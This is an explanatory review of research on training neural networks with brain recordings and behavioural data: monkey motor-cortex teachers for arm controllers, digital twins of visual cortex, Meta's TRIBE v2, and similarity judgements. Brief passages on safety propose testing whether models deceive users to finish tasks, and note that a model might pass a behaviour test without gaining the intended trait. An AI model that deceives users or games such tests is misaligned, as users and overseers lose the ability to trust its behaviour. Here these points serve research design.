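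Asking people for their judgements is also cheaper than scanning them. The participants in the moral judgement study had already rated every scenario, and Karpov and colleagues' best DeBERTa model reached 92.3% on ETHICS without fMRI data. By the roadmap's estimates, speech conveys more information per second than current methods extract from fMRI. Researchers can also record how people work towards an answer. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) examines whether training language models to imitate people's actions makes the models' way of doing a task more human-like.

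Scans might still reveal inner states that people cannot or will not report, and the roadmap's examples include malice and sycophancy. To learn which pattern of brain activity indicates malice, researchers need scans from situations in which they already know a person's intentions, for example because they instructed some participants to deceive others. However, an instructed lie in a scanner may produce different brain activity from a real one.

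### Copying only the useful traits

In response, the roadmap proposes that developers copy only selected properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). It predicts that this will be easiest for properties researchers can describe as a computation or an algorithm. A brain loss does not select these properties by itself, so researchers have to select them through how they collect and use the recordings.

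Researchers could choose which brain region to train a model on. The results of Sourati and colleagues suggest that this choice can select the subject matter a model learns, since models that focus on social matters predict activity in social regions better. It is much less clear that the choice can select a good trait. People probably use the same regions to understand what a friend needs and what a victim will believe, so a model that matched those regions closely might get better at both helping and manipulating.

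Researchers could also choose which differences between responses the model should learn. Suppose a region's average responses to four scenarios are:

| | Victim is a stranger | Victim is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by accident | 2 | 4 |
| Harm on purpose | 6 | 8 |

Training a model with a brain loss on all four numbers teaches it that intention matters and that friends matter more than strangers. If researchers first average over victims who are friends and victims who are strangers, the targets become 3 for accidents and 7 for deliberate harm. Averaging keeps the difference of 4 for intention but removes the difference of 2 for friendship.

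This works only for biases that researchers know about and have built into the experiment, and others would remain in the averages. If researchers already know that intention should matter and friendship should not, they can write training examples that teach this. The recordings would have to add something finer, such as how much weight people give to carelessness, which lies between accident and intention. Again, the recordings can't be used to determine whether people's weighting is right.

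The remaining approach is to train on whatever data is available and keep only the models that behave better. Xiao and colleagues did something similar when they kept the steering directions that corrected an answer. Using this approach to teach values would require a reliable test of good behaviour, and a model might pass the test without acquiring the intended trait.

### Evidence for a safety benefit by late 2026

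Work published since 2024 has not clearly changed the roadmap's finding that no one had demonstrated a benefit directly relevant to safety.

The reasoning experiment shows that training on fMRI recordings of higher cognition may improve a language model's accuracy, which no one had shown when the roadmap appeared. But deduction is a general capability, and a model that reasons better can also pursue a harmful goal more effectively. The roadmap favours methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Resistance to adversarial attacks is closer to a safety property, but no experiment has shown that brain-guided image networks resist attacks better than adversarially trained ones.

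In their 2026 paper, Mineault and colleagues describe the evidence for brain-tuning as "glimpses". They cite audio and video models that performed better on tasks involving meaning and social understanding after being tuned on brain activity. They argue that recordings would be most valuable for abilities that barely show up in ordinary training data, such as judging one's own competence and understanding other people's feelings. A model that accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong would be safer to rely on. But they say that the large recordings needed to train such abilities do not exist, and that it remains an empirical question whether this kind of training would instil them.

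*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a growing number of researchers think brain-based training matters for safety, because human-like internal processes may make a model rely less on shortcuts. It describes a brain-tuned speech model that needed less data and generalised better, but this result does not directly concern honesty or moral judgement.

A direct test would start with a behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether a model misleads a user when that would help it complete a task. Researchers would record the brain activity of people facing similar choices, then train one model on the recordings and another on what the same people said and did. If the first model deceived users less often than the second in unfamiliar situations, and a version trained on shuffled recordings showed no such improvement, the recordings would have supplied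 useful information missing from the people's words and actions.

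## Arm controllers trained on monkey motor cortex

Kapitonova and Ball tested whether recordings from motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement, can help train a network to control a simulated arm as it reaches for a target. Reaching can be scored by how far the arm misses the target, so nobody has to decide whose judgement to copy. Their method, neuro-distillation, used recordings from single neurons in three macaques. The study's six controls distinguish between more possible explanations than the controls in the earlier experiments did.

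### Building the teacher

The monkeys' reaches came from public datasets. Kapitonova and Ball sorted each animal's reaches into 36 groups, or conditions. For two of the monkeys, the conditions combined 12 directions with three ranges of distance. The researchers averaged the neural activity within each condition and divided it into 40 steps of 10 milliseconds.

They then reduced the data in two stages. First, they used principal component analysis to replace the activity of individual neurons with 12 weighted sums that captured as much of the variation as possible. Then they used regression to find the four combinations of these sums that best predicted the hand's position and velocity along two axes. Each combination defines a direction in the 12-dimensional space, and the teacher contains only the activity along these four directions.

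The teacher is still neural activity, not a copy of the hand's path. Suppose activity along one direction follows the hand's sideways velocity closely in most reaches but rises far above it in a few. The teacher includes that excess, even though the hand's movement doesn't predict it.

### The controllers and their loss

The simulated arm moved in a plane and had two joints and six muscles. Each reach covered 10 cm in 400 milliseconds. One controller was a 128-unit GRU, a recurrent network whose state at each step depends on its previous state. It received updates about the target, the fingertip and the muscles every 10 milliseconds. The other was a small Transformer that received only the starting situation and the target, and produced all 40 steps of muscle commands at once.

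Both controllers minimised:

L = L_reach − α · min(1, i/60) · ρ

L_reach is based on the squared distance between fingertip and target over the last 15 steps. ρ is the average of 12 canonical correlations between the controller's internal activity and the teacher, and the minus sign means that a better match lowers the loss. i is the training update number, up to 700. The weight on ρ is α/2 at update 30 and α from update 60 onward. Because the teacher has only four dimensions, ρ cannot rise much above 4/12, or 0.33. With α at 1.5, a perfect match would lower the loss by about 0.5.

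CCA compares weighted sums, so no unit has to imitate a particular neuron. This suits the data, because electrodes pick up different neurons from one day to the next. Kapitonova and Ball cite studies in which CCA found the same patterns of motor activity across recording sessions and even across animals. They contrast their method with nuSim, which fits selected units to individual neurons. nuSim is meant to reproduce motor cortex faithfully, and its developers have not shown that it controls movement better.

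A GRU can also satisfy the loss with only four of the 128 dimensions of its activity, leaving the rest unconstrained by the loss. A small penalty in the CCA calculation keeps very weak signals from counting as a full match.

### Six alternatives to the brain

If a controller trained with the cortical teacher beats one trained on the task alone, the benefit could come from almost any property of the teacher. Kapitonova and Ball therefore built five other teachers, each reproducing only some of the cortical teacher's properties. They used the same loss and tried the same 40 values of α for all of them.

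| Control | What the controller matched | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Nothing | Practice at reaching is enough |
| Gaussian | Smooth random signals, with variance spread over 12 components as in the cortical data | Any smooth signal with this spread would help |
| Poisson | Simulated neurons with the animal's typical firing rates | The statistics of firing would help |
| Shuffled | Real cortical activity, assigned to the wrong reaches | The time course of cortical activity would help, whatever the reach |
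| Ring | A code for the target's direction, plus random signals | Knowing the direction is enough |
| Behaviour | The hand's recorded position and velocity | The recordings only convey how the monkey moved |

The ring teacher's main signals are the cosine and sine of the target's angle, scaled up steadily during the reach. Activity in both motor cortex and the ordinary controllers is already organised by direction, so the ring teacher is a control that tests whether emphasising this organisation is enough.

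The behaviour teacher is the hardest to outperform. It contains the hand's position and velocity at five moments from 100 milliseconds before to 100 milliseconds after the current step, reduced to four components. Kapitonova and Ball chose it because it performed best of several candidates in preliminary tests.

### How much the cortical teacher helped

The table shows median squared error, in mm², on the 28 targets used to train the controllers:

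| Controller | Task only | Ring | Behaviour | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Monkey 1 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| GRU, Monkey 2 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| GRU, Monkey 3 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer, Monkey 1 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Transformer, Monkey 2 | 31.4 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Transformer, Monkey 3 | 28.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

Training with the cortical teacher reduced the squared error by 12.9% to 72.5% compared with task-only training, which means the typical miss shrank by about 7% to 48%. In the best case, the typical miss fell from 5.6 to 2.9 mm along each axis.

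Much of this improvement did not require neural data. In every row, the behaviour teacher cut the error by at least 65% as much as the cortical teacher did, and in two rows it cut the error by more than the cortical teacher. For the Transformer and Monkey 2, where the cortical teacher did best, the ring teacher alone cut the error by 60% and the Gaussian signals cut it by 41%.

Kapitonova and Ball also tested eight targets that they had withheld from the controllers and eight new directions. With the trained targets, this makes 18 comparisons across the two controllers and three monkeys. The cortical teacher had the lowest median error in ten and the behaviour teacher in the other eight. The cortical teacher's ten were all six comparisons for Monkey 2, three of six for Monkey 3 and one of six for Monkey 1.

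For the statistical tests, they combined all the controllers and animals. The table shows how much lower the error was with the cortical teacher than with each control:

| Control | Trained targets | Withheld targets | New directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 42.2% | 30.7% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian | 41.8% | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| Poisson | 38.9% | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| Shuffled | 51.1% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
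| Ring | 36.8% | 29.5% | 26.8% |
| Behaviour | 26.9% | 15.2% | 16.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, 17 of the 18 differences were significant. The exception was the comparison with the behaviour teacher on withheld targets (p = 0.093). The shuffled recordings failed, which is strong evidence that the match between neural activity and movement matters.

The cortical teacher's advantage over the behaviour teacher is less certain. The 26.9% figure comes from 50 training runs and has a 95% interval of 14.7% to 41.0%. The same kind of average over the medians from all 100 runs gives about 14%. Without Monkey 2, the cortical teacher is about 2% worse than the behaviour teacher, so almost all the evidence that neural activity adds something to a record of the movement comes from that one animal.

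The generalisation tests are also easy. The teacher was built partly from the withheld targets, and some of the new directions were only one degree from an old one. At a distance of 10 cm, one degree is 1.7 mm, which is less than the controllers' typical miss. Errors were much higher on new directions only with Monkey 1's targets, probably because those targets left wider gaps between directions. With them, the cortex-trained Transformer's error rose from 12.2 to 66.6 mm², almost the same as the 65.7 mm² with the behaviour teacher.

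### Noisy senses

The GRUs trained without noise, and Kapitonova and Ball then added random errors to all the networks' sensory inputs at every step. The position errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 10 cm, which is very large for a 10 cm reach, and affected the controller's information about both the target and the fingertip.

Averaged over the four noise levels, the cortex-trained GRUs missed by 26 to 31 mm along each axis and the task-only GRUs by 41 to 42 mm. Noise also increased the error of the cortex-trained GRUs less, so their advantage did not come only from being more accurate to begin with. For all three monkeys, they beat every control except the behaviour control. They did significantly better than the behaviour control for Monkey 2, but the difference was not significant for the other two.

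### Trajectory tangling

As an arm moves, the activity of a network traces a path, or trajectory, through the space of its possible states. The trajectory is tangled where two similar states lead in different directions. For each moment i, Kapitonova and Ball calculated:

Q_i = the largest value, over all moments j, of ‖v_i − v_j‖² / (‖x_i − x_j‖² + 0.1s²)

Here x is the network's state, v is its rate of change, and s² is the total variance of the states. The term 0.1s² keeps the ratio from becoming enormous when two states coincide. Suppose s² is 1 and two states are 0.2 apart, so the denominator is 0.2² + 0.1 = 0.14. If their rates of change differ by 0.1, the ratio is 0.01/0.14, or about 0.07. If they differ by 1, it is about 7.

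Muscle activity is often tangled. For example, the biceps and triceps may tense together at two different moments, after which the biceps relaxes in one case and the triceps in the other. This is harmless for muscles because they follow commands from elsewhere. But in a network that generates each state largely from the previous one, a little noise at such a point can lead to the wrong sequence of states.

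In *Neural Dynamics and the Geometry of Population Activity*, Russo (2019) recorded from monkeys turning a pedal by hand. Motor cortex activity was less tangled than muscle activity at 99.9% of moments in one monkey and 96.6% in the other. Neural trajectories can avoid tangling by using extra dimensions. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (2025) describes cycling data in which the paths for forward and backward pedalling seem to cross in two dimensions but are well separated in a third.

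The cortical teacher reduced the GRUs' median tangling by 55.5%, 68.1% and 48.1% for the three monkeys. For Monkeys 1 and 2, tangling was lower with the cortical teacher than with any other. Low tangling is a known property of motor cortex, and neither the loss nor the choice of α rewarded it, so the reduction is better evidence of transfer than a higher CCA score would be. Kapitonova and Ball also measured tangling in all 128 dimensions, most of which the CCA term did not constrain.

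It is less clear that low tangling had to come from a brain. All five alternative teachers also reduced tangling, including the random ones, and for Monkey 3 the behaviour teacher reduced it more than the cortical one did. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds*, Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) trained networks without neural data, only to reproduce monkeys' muscle activity at different speeds, and these networks also had low tangling. Russo had trained 463 networks on muscle activity, and nearly all were less tangled than the muscle activity they imitated.

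The same question arises for rotational activity, another typical feature of motor cortex, which Kapitonova and Ball suggest may also transfer. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) studied the role of rotational activity in a robotic system, then looked for the same role in recordings from 141 monkey neurons.

Across the 21 combinations of monkey and training method, tangling and reaching error had a rank correlation of 0.69. That correlation would be expected whether low tangling causes accuracy or only accompanies it, so low tangling could be a by-product of good control.

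The teacher may also have been more tangled than motor cortex itself. Russo argued that motor cortex stays untangled because it combines muscle-like commands with additional signals. Kapitonova and Ball may have discarded many of those signals by keeping only the four directions that best predict the hand's movement. They measured tangling in the cortex using all 12 components, so their result doesn't show how tangled the four-dimensional teacher was. A GRU trained without recordings to reduce its own tangling directly would be a useful seventh control.

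### Other objections

The cortical teacher also contains behavioural information by design, because its dimensions were selected by how well they predict movement. The gain over task-only training therefore can't be credited to neural activity alone. The behaviour control largely addresses this problem, but it is an imperfect match because its variance is distributed differently from the cortical teacher's and, for two of the monkeys, the neural and movement data cover different time windows.

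The experiments did not compare the cortical teacher with a more practical one, a larger controller trained for longer. A simulator can generate any number of reaches, so a developer could train such a controller and use it for ordinary distillation. All the controllers here stopped training after 700 updates, so the cortical teacher may have helped them learn faster without improving the accuracy they could eventually reach.

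The task is also much simpler than most robot control, since the arm only reaches across a plane from one starting posture, with no objects to grasp or avoid. The statistical tests treat training runs as the independent observations, so they show that the results hold for training runs from new random starting points with these three datasets, but not that a fourth monkey would give the same result.

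The work is a preprint by two authors, both affiliated with the University of Freiburg and a company, NeuroMentum AI. If the company has a commercial interest in neuro-distillation, independent replication is more important. But they kept every training run and reported the eight comparisons that the behaviour teacher won.

### Human neurons and driving scenes

In *Brain2Model Learning*, Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human recordings in two experiments. In the first, six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes watched a sequence of pictures and pressed a button to accept or reject each one. They had to remember which picture was the current target, and the target changed each time they accepted it correctly. The recordings covered 371 neurons, more than half of them in the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

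The researchers compressed this activity to seven signals and trained a GRU to do the same task while matching them. The loss rewarded the GRU for matching the brain's response to the same event more closely than responses to other events. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 98.7%, or about 60% fewer errors. This was the best result from ten strengths of the brain-matching term, each tested in ten runs.

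In the second experiment, nine people drove through a virtual city while 64 scalp electrodes recorded EEG. Aquino and colleagues used a network that compresses a picture of a road to 64 numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained each number to match one electrode, a one-to-one pairing that CCA does not require. The reconstruction error fell from 0.080 to as little as 0.071. They left out five of the 110 runs because training had become unstable. The network does not steer, so this result does not show that EEG improves driving.

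As a control, the researchers replaced the brain data with random noise, which did worse in both experiments. They accept that the benefit could still come partly from the statistical structure of the recordings and recommend controls with permuted or matched synthetic data.

The motor cortex results suggest that random noise is easier to beat than the behaviour teacher. In the memory experiment, a closer equivalent of that teacher would use the patients' button presses and reaction times. A simple clock would be another useful control, because the method that compressed the recordings used the time within each trial as a guide, so the seven signals may largely reflect how long a picture had been on the screen.

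## How much brain data is needed, and what could replace it

The reasoning experiment used about 15 minutes of fMRI from each person, and one of the speech experiments used 48 hours from three people. When training on brain recordings fails, researchers often suspect they had too little data, as Karpov and colleagues did after their null result on moral judgement. The best estimates of how much more data would help come from digital twins, which are networks that predict how particular recorded neurons respond to new stimuli.

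### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

Most digital twins of visual cortex have two main parts. The core turns a picture into a list of features, which are the same for every neuron. The readout then predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of those features:

predicted response of neuron i = w_i · f(picture)

Suppose the core computes two features, the strength of vertical and of horizontal edges. A neuron with weights (2, 0) responds only to vertical edges, and one with weights (0.5, 1) responds to both but prefers horizontal ones. These weights describe particular cells in one animal, so they are of no use to another network. A student network would get only the core's features. Even if it trains on the predicted responses, as in the V1 experiments with mice and monkeys, it can't learn from them a distinction that the core doesn't make.

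For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Besides the core and the readout, their twin has two modules. One uses eye position to determine what the mouse saw on the screen, and the other accounts for running and pupil size. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from around 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice.

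They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to four new mice. For comparison, they trained the whole network from scratch on each new mouse. They scored both versions by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the noise ceiling. The networks trained from scratch needed over an hour of recordings from each mouse to exceed a median score of 0.65 in all four mice, while those with the frozen core needed less than half an hour.

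The shared core also helped predict neurons' responses to kinds of stimuli that no part of the network had trained on, including still photographs, moving dots and noise patterns. For drifting striped patches, 16 minutes of natural video were enough to score above 0.55, while the networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. Wang and colleagues also estimated which edge orientation each neuron prefers, once from its real responses and once from the twin's predictions. Among the most selective 11% of neurons, the two estimates typically differed by 4 degrees.

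A score of 0.65 means that the twin captures roughly 42% of the explainable variance (0.65 squared), so it misses more than half of the neurons' repeatable response. The twin also covers only part of the visual system, in mice that watched passively with their heads held still.

### Scaling with recording time

Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies that had built digital twins of visual areas. They found that the share of explainable variance follows an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, in the logarithm of recording time:

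explained share = σ(a · log t + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the recording time, a is the slope, and c determines how much data the curve needs to reach 50%. Extending the curves to an explained share of 80% gave these projections:

| Visual area | Recording time for 80% |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8 hours |
| Macaque V4 | 26 hours |

A single session with current electrodes lasts three to four hours at most. For V4, researchers would therefore need electrodes that stay in place for days, or a method such as calcium imaging that can find the same cells again.

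These projections are best cases. Nearly all the studies used still photographs, and the test photographs were similar to the training ones. The studies also prepared their data differently, so the gap between macaque and mouse V1 may have little to do with the animals themselves. Many researchers analyse only neurons that respond reliably, which makes projections based on those neurons too optimistic for the rest. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, for example, recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and kept 14,504.

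For the readout, the curve has a simple explanation. Suppose the core is correct and the readout has to estimate M weights from N noisy responses. If the noise has s times the variance of the neuron's true response, the roadmap's appendix derives:

explained share ≈ N / (N + M · s)

With 100 weights and an s of 10, a neuron needs 1,000 responses to reach 50% and 4,000 to reach 80%. The formula is a sigmoid in the natural logarithm of N with a slope of 1.

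More data for the readout cannot correct a bad core. For example, many V1 neurons respond to an edge wherever it falls within a small area. If the core only passes on the brightness of each pixel, no weighted sum of its outputs can reproduce that behaviour. A bad core therefore limits the maximum score. It also slows the readout's learning, because the part of the response that the core can't represent acts like extra noise.

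### Why the core is the expensive part

To separate the two effects, Mineault and colleagues used mouse V1 data that Lurz and colleagues published in 2021. They assumed that the ceiling set by the core also follows a sigmoid, but in the logarithm of recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. The fitted slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

Going from 50% to 80% requires the quantity inside the sigmoid to increase from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.386. With these slopes, that takes about 3.4 times as much data for the readout (e^(1.386/1.13)) and about 10,000 times as much for the core (e^(1.386/0.15)).

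| Data, as a multiple of what gives 50% | Readout | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.4 | 80% | 55% |
| 10 | 93% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 80% |

The roadmap does not specify the base of its logarithms. The calculation assumes natural logarithms because the fitted readout slope is close to 1, the theoretical value for that base only. With base 10, the multiples would be about 17 for the readout and nearly two billion for the core.

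The projections of 3, 8 and 26 hours describe how long researchers must record a neuron to predict it well, not what it would take to build a good teacher. Mineault and colleagues think two to three hours per neuron could be enough if the core is trained on data from many sessions and animals, but researchers would have to record those sessions first. Similarly, in the speech studies, a new listener needed little data only after other people had spent many hours in the scanner.

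The core's 10,000-fold increase in data could come from recording more neurons instead of recording for more hours. According to the roadmap, the number of neurons that researchers can image at once doubles about every 1.6 years, and the number they can record with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years. A 10,000-fold increase takes just over 13 doublings, or about 21 years for imaging and 69 for electrodes. Pooling recordings from many laboratories could achieve that increase sooner.

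*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used the largest pooled dataset so far, combining 323 sessions from 73 mice, with over 2.3 million neurons and more than 150 billion measurements of activity. At the sampling rates used, that is between three and seven million neuron-hours, compared with roughly 120,000 for the core that Wang and colleagues trained. If the slope of 0.15 applied here, an increase of that size would raise a core from 50% to between 62% and 65%.

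Willeke and colleagues found that more data kept improving their models, but making the models larger soon stopped helping. They conclude that models of the mouse visual cortex, a relatively simple system, are still trained on too little data. They also speculate that much larger datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as some researchers have reported for language models, but their results show only steady improvement.

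The slope of 0.15 is an unreliable basis for planning. It comes from one dataset and one family of networks, and the 10,000-fold figure extrapolates it far beyond the data. A core that starts from a trained network, or a better architecture, might need much less data. V1 may also be simple enough for a small core, since the minimodel study describes V1 neurons in mice and monkeys with two-layer networks. According to the roadmap, higher visual areas will probably need more elaborate cores, which would make it harder to transfer object recognition or reasoning.

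A good prediction score also doesn't show what the core has learned. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, each with a different visual encoder (the part that processes the picture). They then froze the encoders and trained simple classifiers on their features to tell apart eight orientations of a striped pattern. Two of the twins predicted neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but the classifier reached 78% accuracy with one twin's features and 61% with the other's. Twins that predicted neurons better did tend to support better classifiers, but a student could still learn quite different things from two twins with similar prediction scores.

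### TRIBE v2 as an artificial teacher

A human digital twin would be more useful for transferring language or social understanding. The largest candidate is Meta's TRIBE v2, the fMRI model that Moussa and Toneva compared with RABBiT. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) built and tested it with more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The main training data were 452 hours of scans from 25 of those people. The researchers used the other 695 to test the model on new people, and in one test they also tuned it on up to an hour of each person's scans.

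TRIBE v2 uses features from three existing Meta models instead of learning them from brain data alone. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, Llama 3.2 processes the text, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 the sound and V-JEPA 2 the video. A transformer then combines their features, and a final layer, fitted to each person, predicts activity for 70,000 voxels.

The predictions are good by the standards of fMRI. They correlated at nearly 0.4 with the average response of 176 people watching film clips, none of whom had contributed training data. The median person's own scan correlated only half as well with that average, mostly because single scans are noisy. Still, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in the average response. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of training time and showed no sign of levelling off.

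Like any artificial network, TRIBE v2 would be a practical teacher, because developers could train a student on its predictions for thousands of hours of material that nobody has watched in a scanner. But d'Ascoli and colleagues tested it as a substitute for experiments on people, not as a teacher for other networks.

TRIBE v2 gets all its information about a film from the three existing models. If V-JEPA 2 discards some detail of a facial expression, and neither the sound nor the text conveys it, that detail cannot affect the predicted brain activity. TRIBE v2's predictions are therefore least useful for training a model on what human brains represent and current models leave out, which is what a brain loss is supposed to provide.

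TRIBE v2 could still teach a student which features matter and how they combine. Brain data determined how much weight each feature gets in each region, so a student might learn to emphasise the features brains respond to most. TRIBE v2 can also compute combinations that none of its input models contains. For example, a region might respond to a face only when the person is speaking. V-JEPA 2 might detect the face and Wav2Vec-BERT the voice, and TRIBE v2's transformer can learn that the region responds only when both are present.

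Two results suggest that such combinations matter. TRIBE v2 predicted brain activity significantly better than a linear model given the same features. Using all three kinds of input improved predictions by up to 50% over the best single kind. The gains were largest where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, an area that combines information from different senses.

A student could also gain from TRIBE v2 without learning anything that came from a brain. A speech model trained on its predictions would indirectly receive Llama's information about the words in the transcript. In the speech experiments, training directly on a text model's activity produced much of the benefit of fMRI. A fair test would train one student on TRIBE v2's predictions and another on the features of its three input models. A third student could be trained on the predictions of a version of TRIBE v2 that had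 learned from fMRI paired with the wrong clips. There would be reason to credit the brain data only if the first student did best.

Robustness to adversarial attacks would be especially hard to transfer in this way. An attack could change V-JEPA 2's features, and TRIBE v2 might then predict a change in brain activity that would not occur in a real brain. A student trained to match that prediction would learn the same error. Digital twins trained from scratch may also have this weakness, because they are ordinary networks fitted to responses to clean pictures.

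In IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording warns against confusing prediction with understanding. This objection matters less here than in neuroscience, because a model used to train AI doesn't have to explain the brain. Its predictions must still be accurate for material unlike its training data, and the article notes that TRIBE v2's predictions still need testing in experiments. TRIBE v2 also treats the brain as a passive observer. It doesn't model how people decide or act, so it offers little to anyone who wants to transfer judgement or planning.

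### What behaviour can provide per second and per dollar

Researchers could also record people's behavior instead of their brain activity. Mineault and colleagues compared the two sources by collecting estimates of how much information each provides per second, in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if both answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely options conveys three bits.

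| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speaking | 39 |
| Other visible behaviour | At most about 10 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding handwriting | 6.6 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| fMRI, identifying what a person saw | 3.2 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 |
| EEG, choosing among flickering targets | 16.9 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

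The high EEG figure is misleading for this purpose. Each target flickers at its own rate, and the EEG shows which one the person is looking at. That works well for operating a keyboard but reveals little about how the person represents anything.

Other rates in the table measure the recovery of information that the researchers already had. When a decoder works out from fMRI which words a person heard, for example, the researchers know the words because they played the recording. The useful information for training a network is how the brain responded to those words, which a decoding rate does not measure. The scans could provide much less than seven bits per second of that information, or more if they contain patterns that current decoders ignore. The table therefore gives a fair idea of the quality of the instruments, but it is a poor guide to how useful their data would be for training.

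Price matters as well as speed. The roadmap does not estimate the price of a bit, but an example with invented prices shows how the comparison works. If an hour of fMRI costs $500 and provides seven bits per second, that is about 50 bits per dollar. If an online volunteer earns $15 an hour for picking the odd one out of three pictures and takes four seconds each time, each choice conveys at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The volunteer therefore provides at most 0.4 bits per second, but up to about 95 bits per dollar. Describing the pictures aloud at 39 bits per second for the same pay would provide more than 9,000 bits per dollar.

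At these prices, behavioural data is by far the better value. Mineault and colleagues don't expect fMRI to get cheap enough to compete, because it needs dedicated rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. They see it as a way to test ideas, and for large-scale data collection they favour implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves. Ultrasound's rate in the table is very low, but it came from a tiny volume of brain, and in theory the method could cover thousands of times more. A preprint on a thin, flexible array of surface electrodes reported 45 bits per second for decoding visual stimuli, but nobody had used the array in people when the roadmap appeared.

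### Similarity judgements as a teacher

Judgements of which pictures belong together are probably the most successful behavioural teacher so far. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes how to turn a limited number of them into training data for any image network:

1. The researchers took an existing vision model and fitted a linear transformation of its features, so that distances between pictures matched people's judgements on THINGS, a collection of object photographs. The fit also took account of how uncertain people were. This adjusted model was the teacher.
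2. They grouped ImageNet photographs by the teacher's features and used the groups to choose sets of three.
3. For each set, they used the teacher's distances to calculate soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a single answer.
4. They trained other image networks to give the same probabilities.

Suppose a set contains a terrier, a wolf and a teapot. The teacher might give a probability of 0.80 that the teapot is the odd one out, 0.15 for the terrier and 0.05 for the wolf. A student might start with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up each of the teacher's probabilities p multiplied by the logarithm of p/q, where q is the student's probability:

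0.80 · ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ 0.36

It falls to zero when the student agrees completely with the teacher. As in ordinary distillation, the small probabilities are also informative, because they show that a terrier is slightly more likely than a wolf to seem out of place.

The students included networks first trained to classify pictures, to match them with captions or to learn without labels. All of them agreed better with people on the THINGS tests, with relative improvements of 21% to 74%. A relative improvement of 21% on a score of 50% would be 10.5 percentage points. The tests measured much the same thing as the training rewarded. But according to the roadmap, the students also learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with pictures unlike those in their training, two of the benefits researchers hope to get from brain data.

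This method resembles a digital twin. Its features come from an existing model, as TRIBE v2's do, and people's judgements only change their emphasis, so the teacher can't add a visual distinction that the original model missed. The change of emphasis was still enough to help, which makes it more plausible that TRIBE v2 could help a student too, but TRIBE v2 would also have to beat this cheaper method. Testing both with the same photographs and students would allow a direct comparison between people's judgements and predicted brain activity.

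### Marked image regions as a teacher

People can also show which parts of a picture they rely on to recognise an object. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used data from ClickMe, an online game whose players had marked these parts in 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

To use these maps, the researchers needed a matching map from the network. They calculated how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, which shows the regions on which it relies. They then added a loss that compared the two maps at several levels of detail:

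L = L_class + λ · (difference between the network's map and the human map)

If players marked a dog's head while the network relied on the grass behind it, the second term of the loss was large even when the network labeled the image "dog". The loss also included a standard penalty on large weights. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way and called the method the neural harmonizer.

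They then tested how well the networks predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. For comparison, they used 135 other networks, including some trained without labels and some trained to resist adversarial attacks. Among these, higher accuracy on ImageNet no longer went with better predictions. The most accurate networks predicted the neurons less well, and their best-fitting units often responded to the background. The six networks trained on human maps predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the other 135, in both monkeys and both recorded areas.

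Linsley and colleagues used a few hundred thousand maps from an online game to make networks more like a monkey's brain, without giving the networks any neural data. Dapello and colleagues had improved their network's match to the same part of the brain by using recordings from it. Linsley and colleagues did not train a version on the recordings, so we don't know which method gives the larger improvement.

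Their test set was also unusual. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers moved each one to as many as 256 positions and recorded the response to every part of it. The data came from 95 recording sites in areas known for responding to faces, though the neurons also responded to other objects and to context. This design is good at showing which part of a picture a neuron responds to, so it may favour networks trained to focus on the right part of a picture. The advantage could be smaller on a standard test with thousands of different pictures.

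The roadmap also describes networks trained on ClickMe that relied less on fine detail and better resisted one type of adversarial attack. These benefits resemble those already reported for brain data in the V1 experiments. For object recognition, clicks and similarity judgements could probably have provided the same information as the recordings used so far, at lower cost.

### When recordings would still be worth their price

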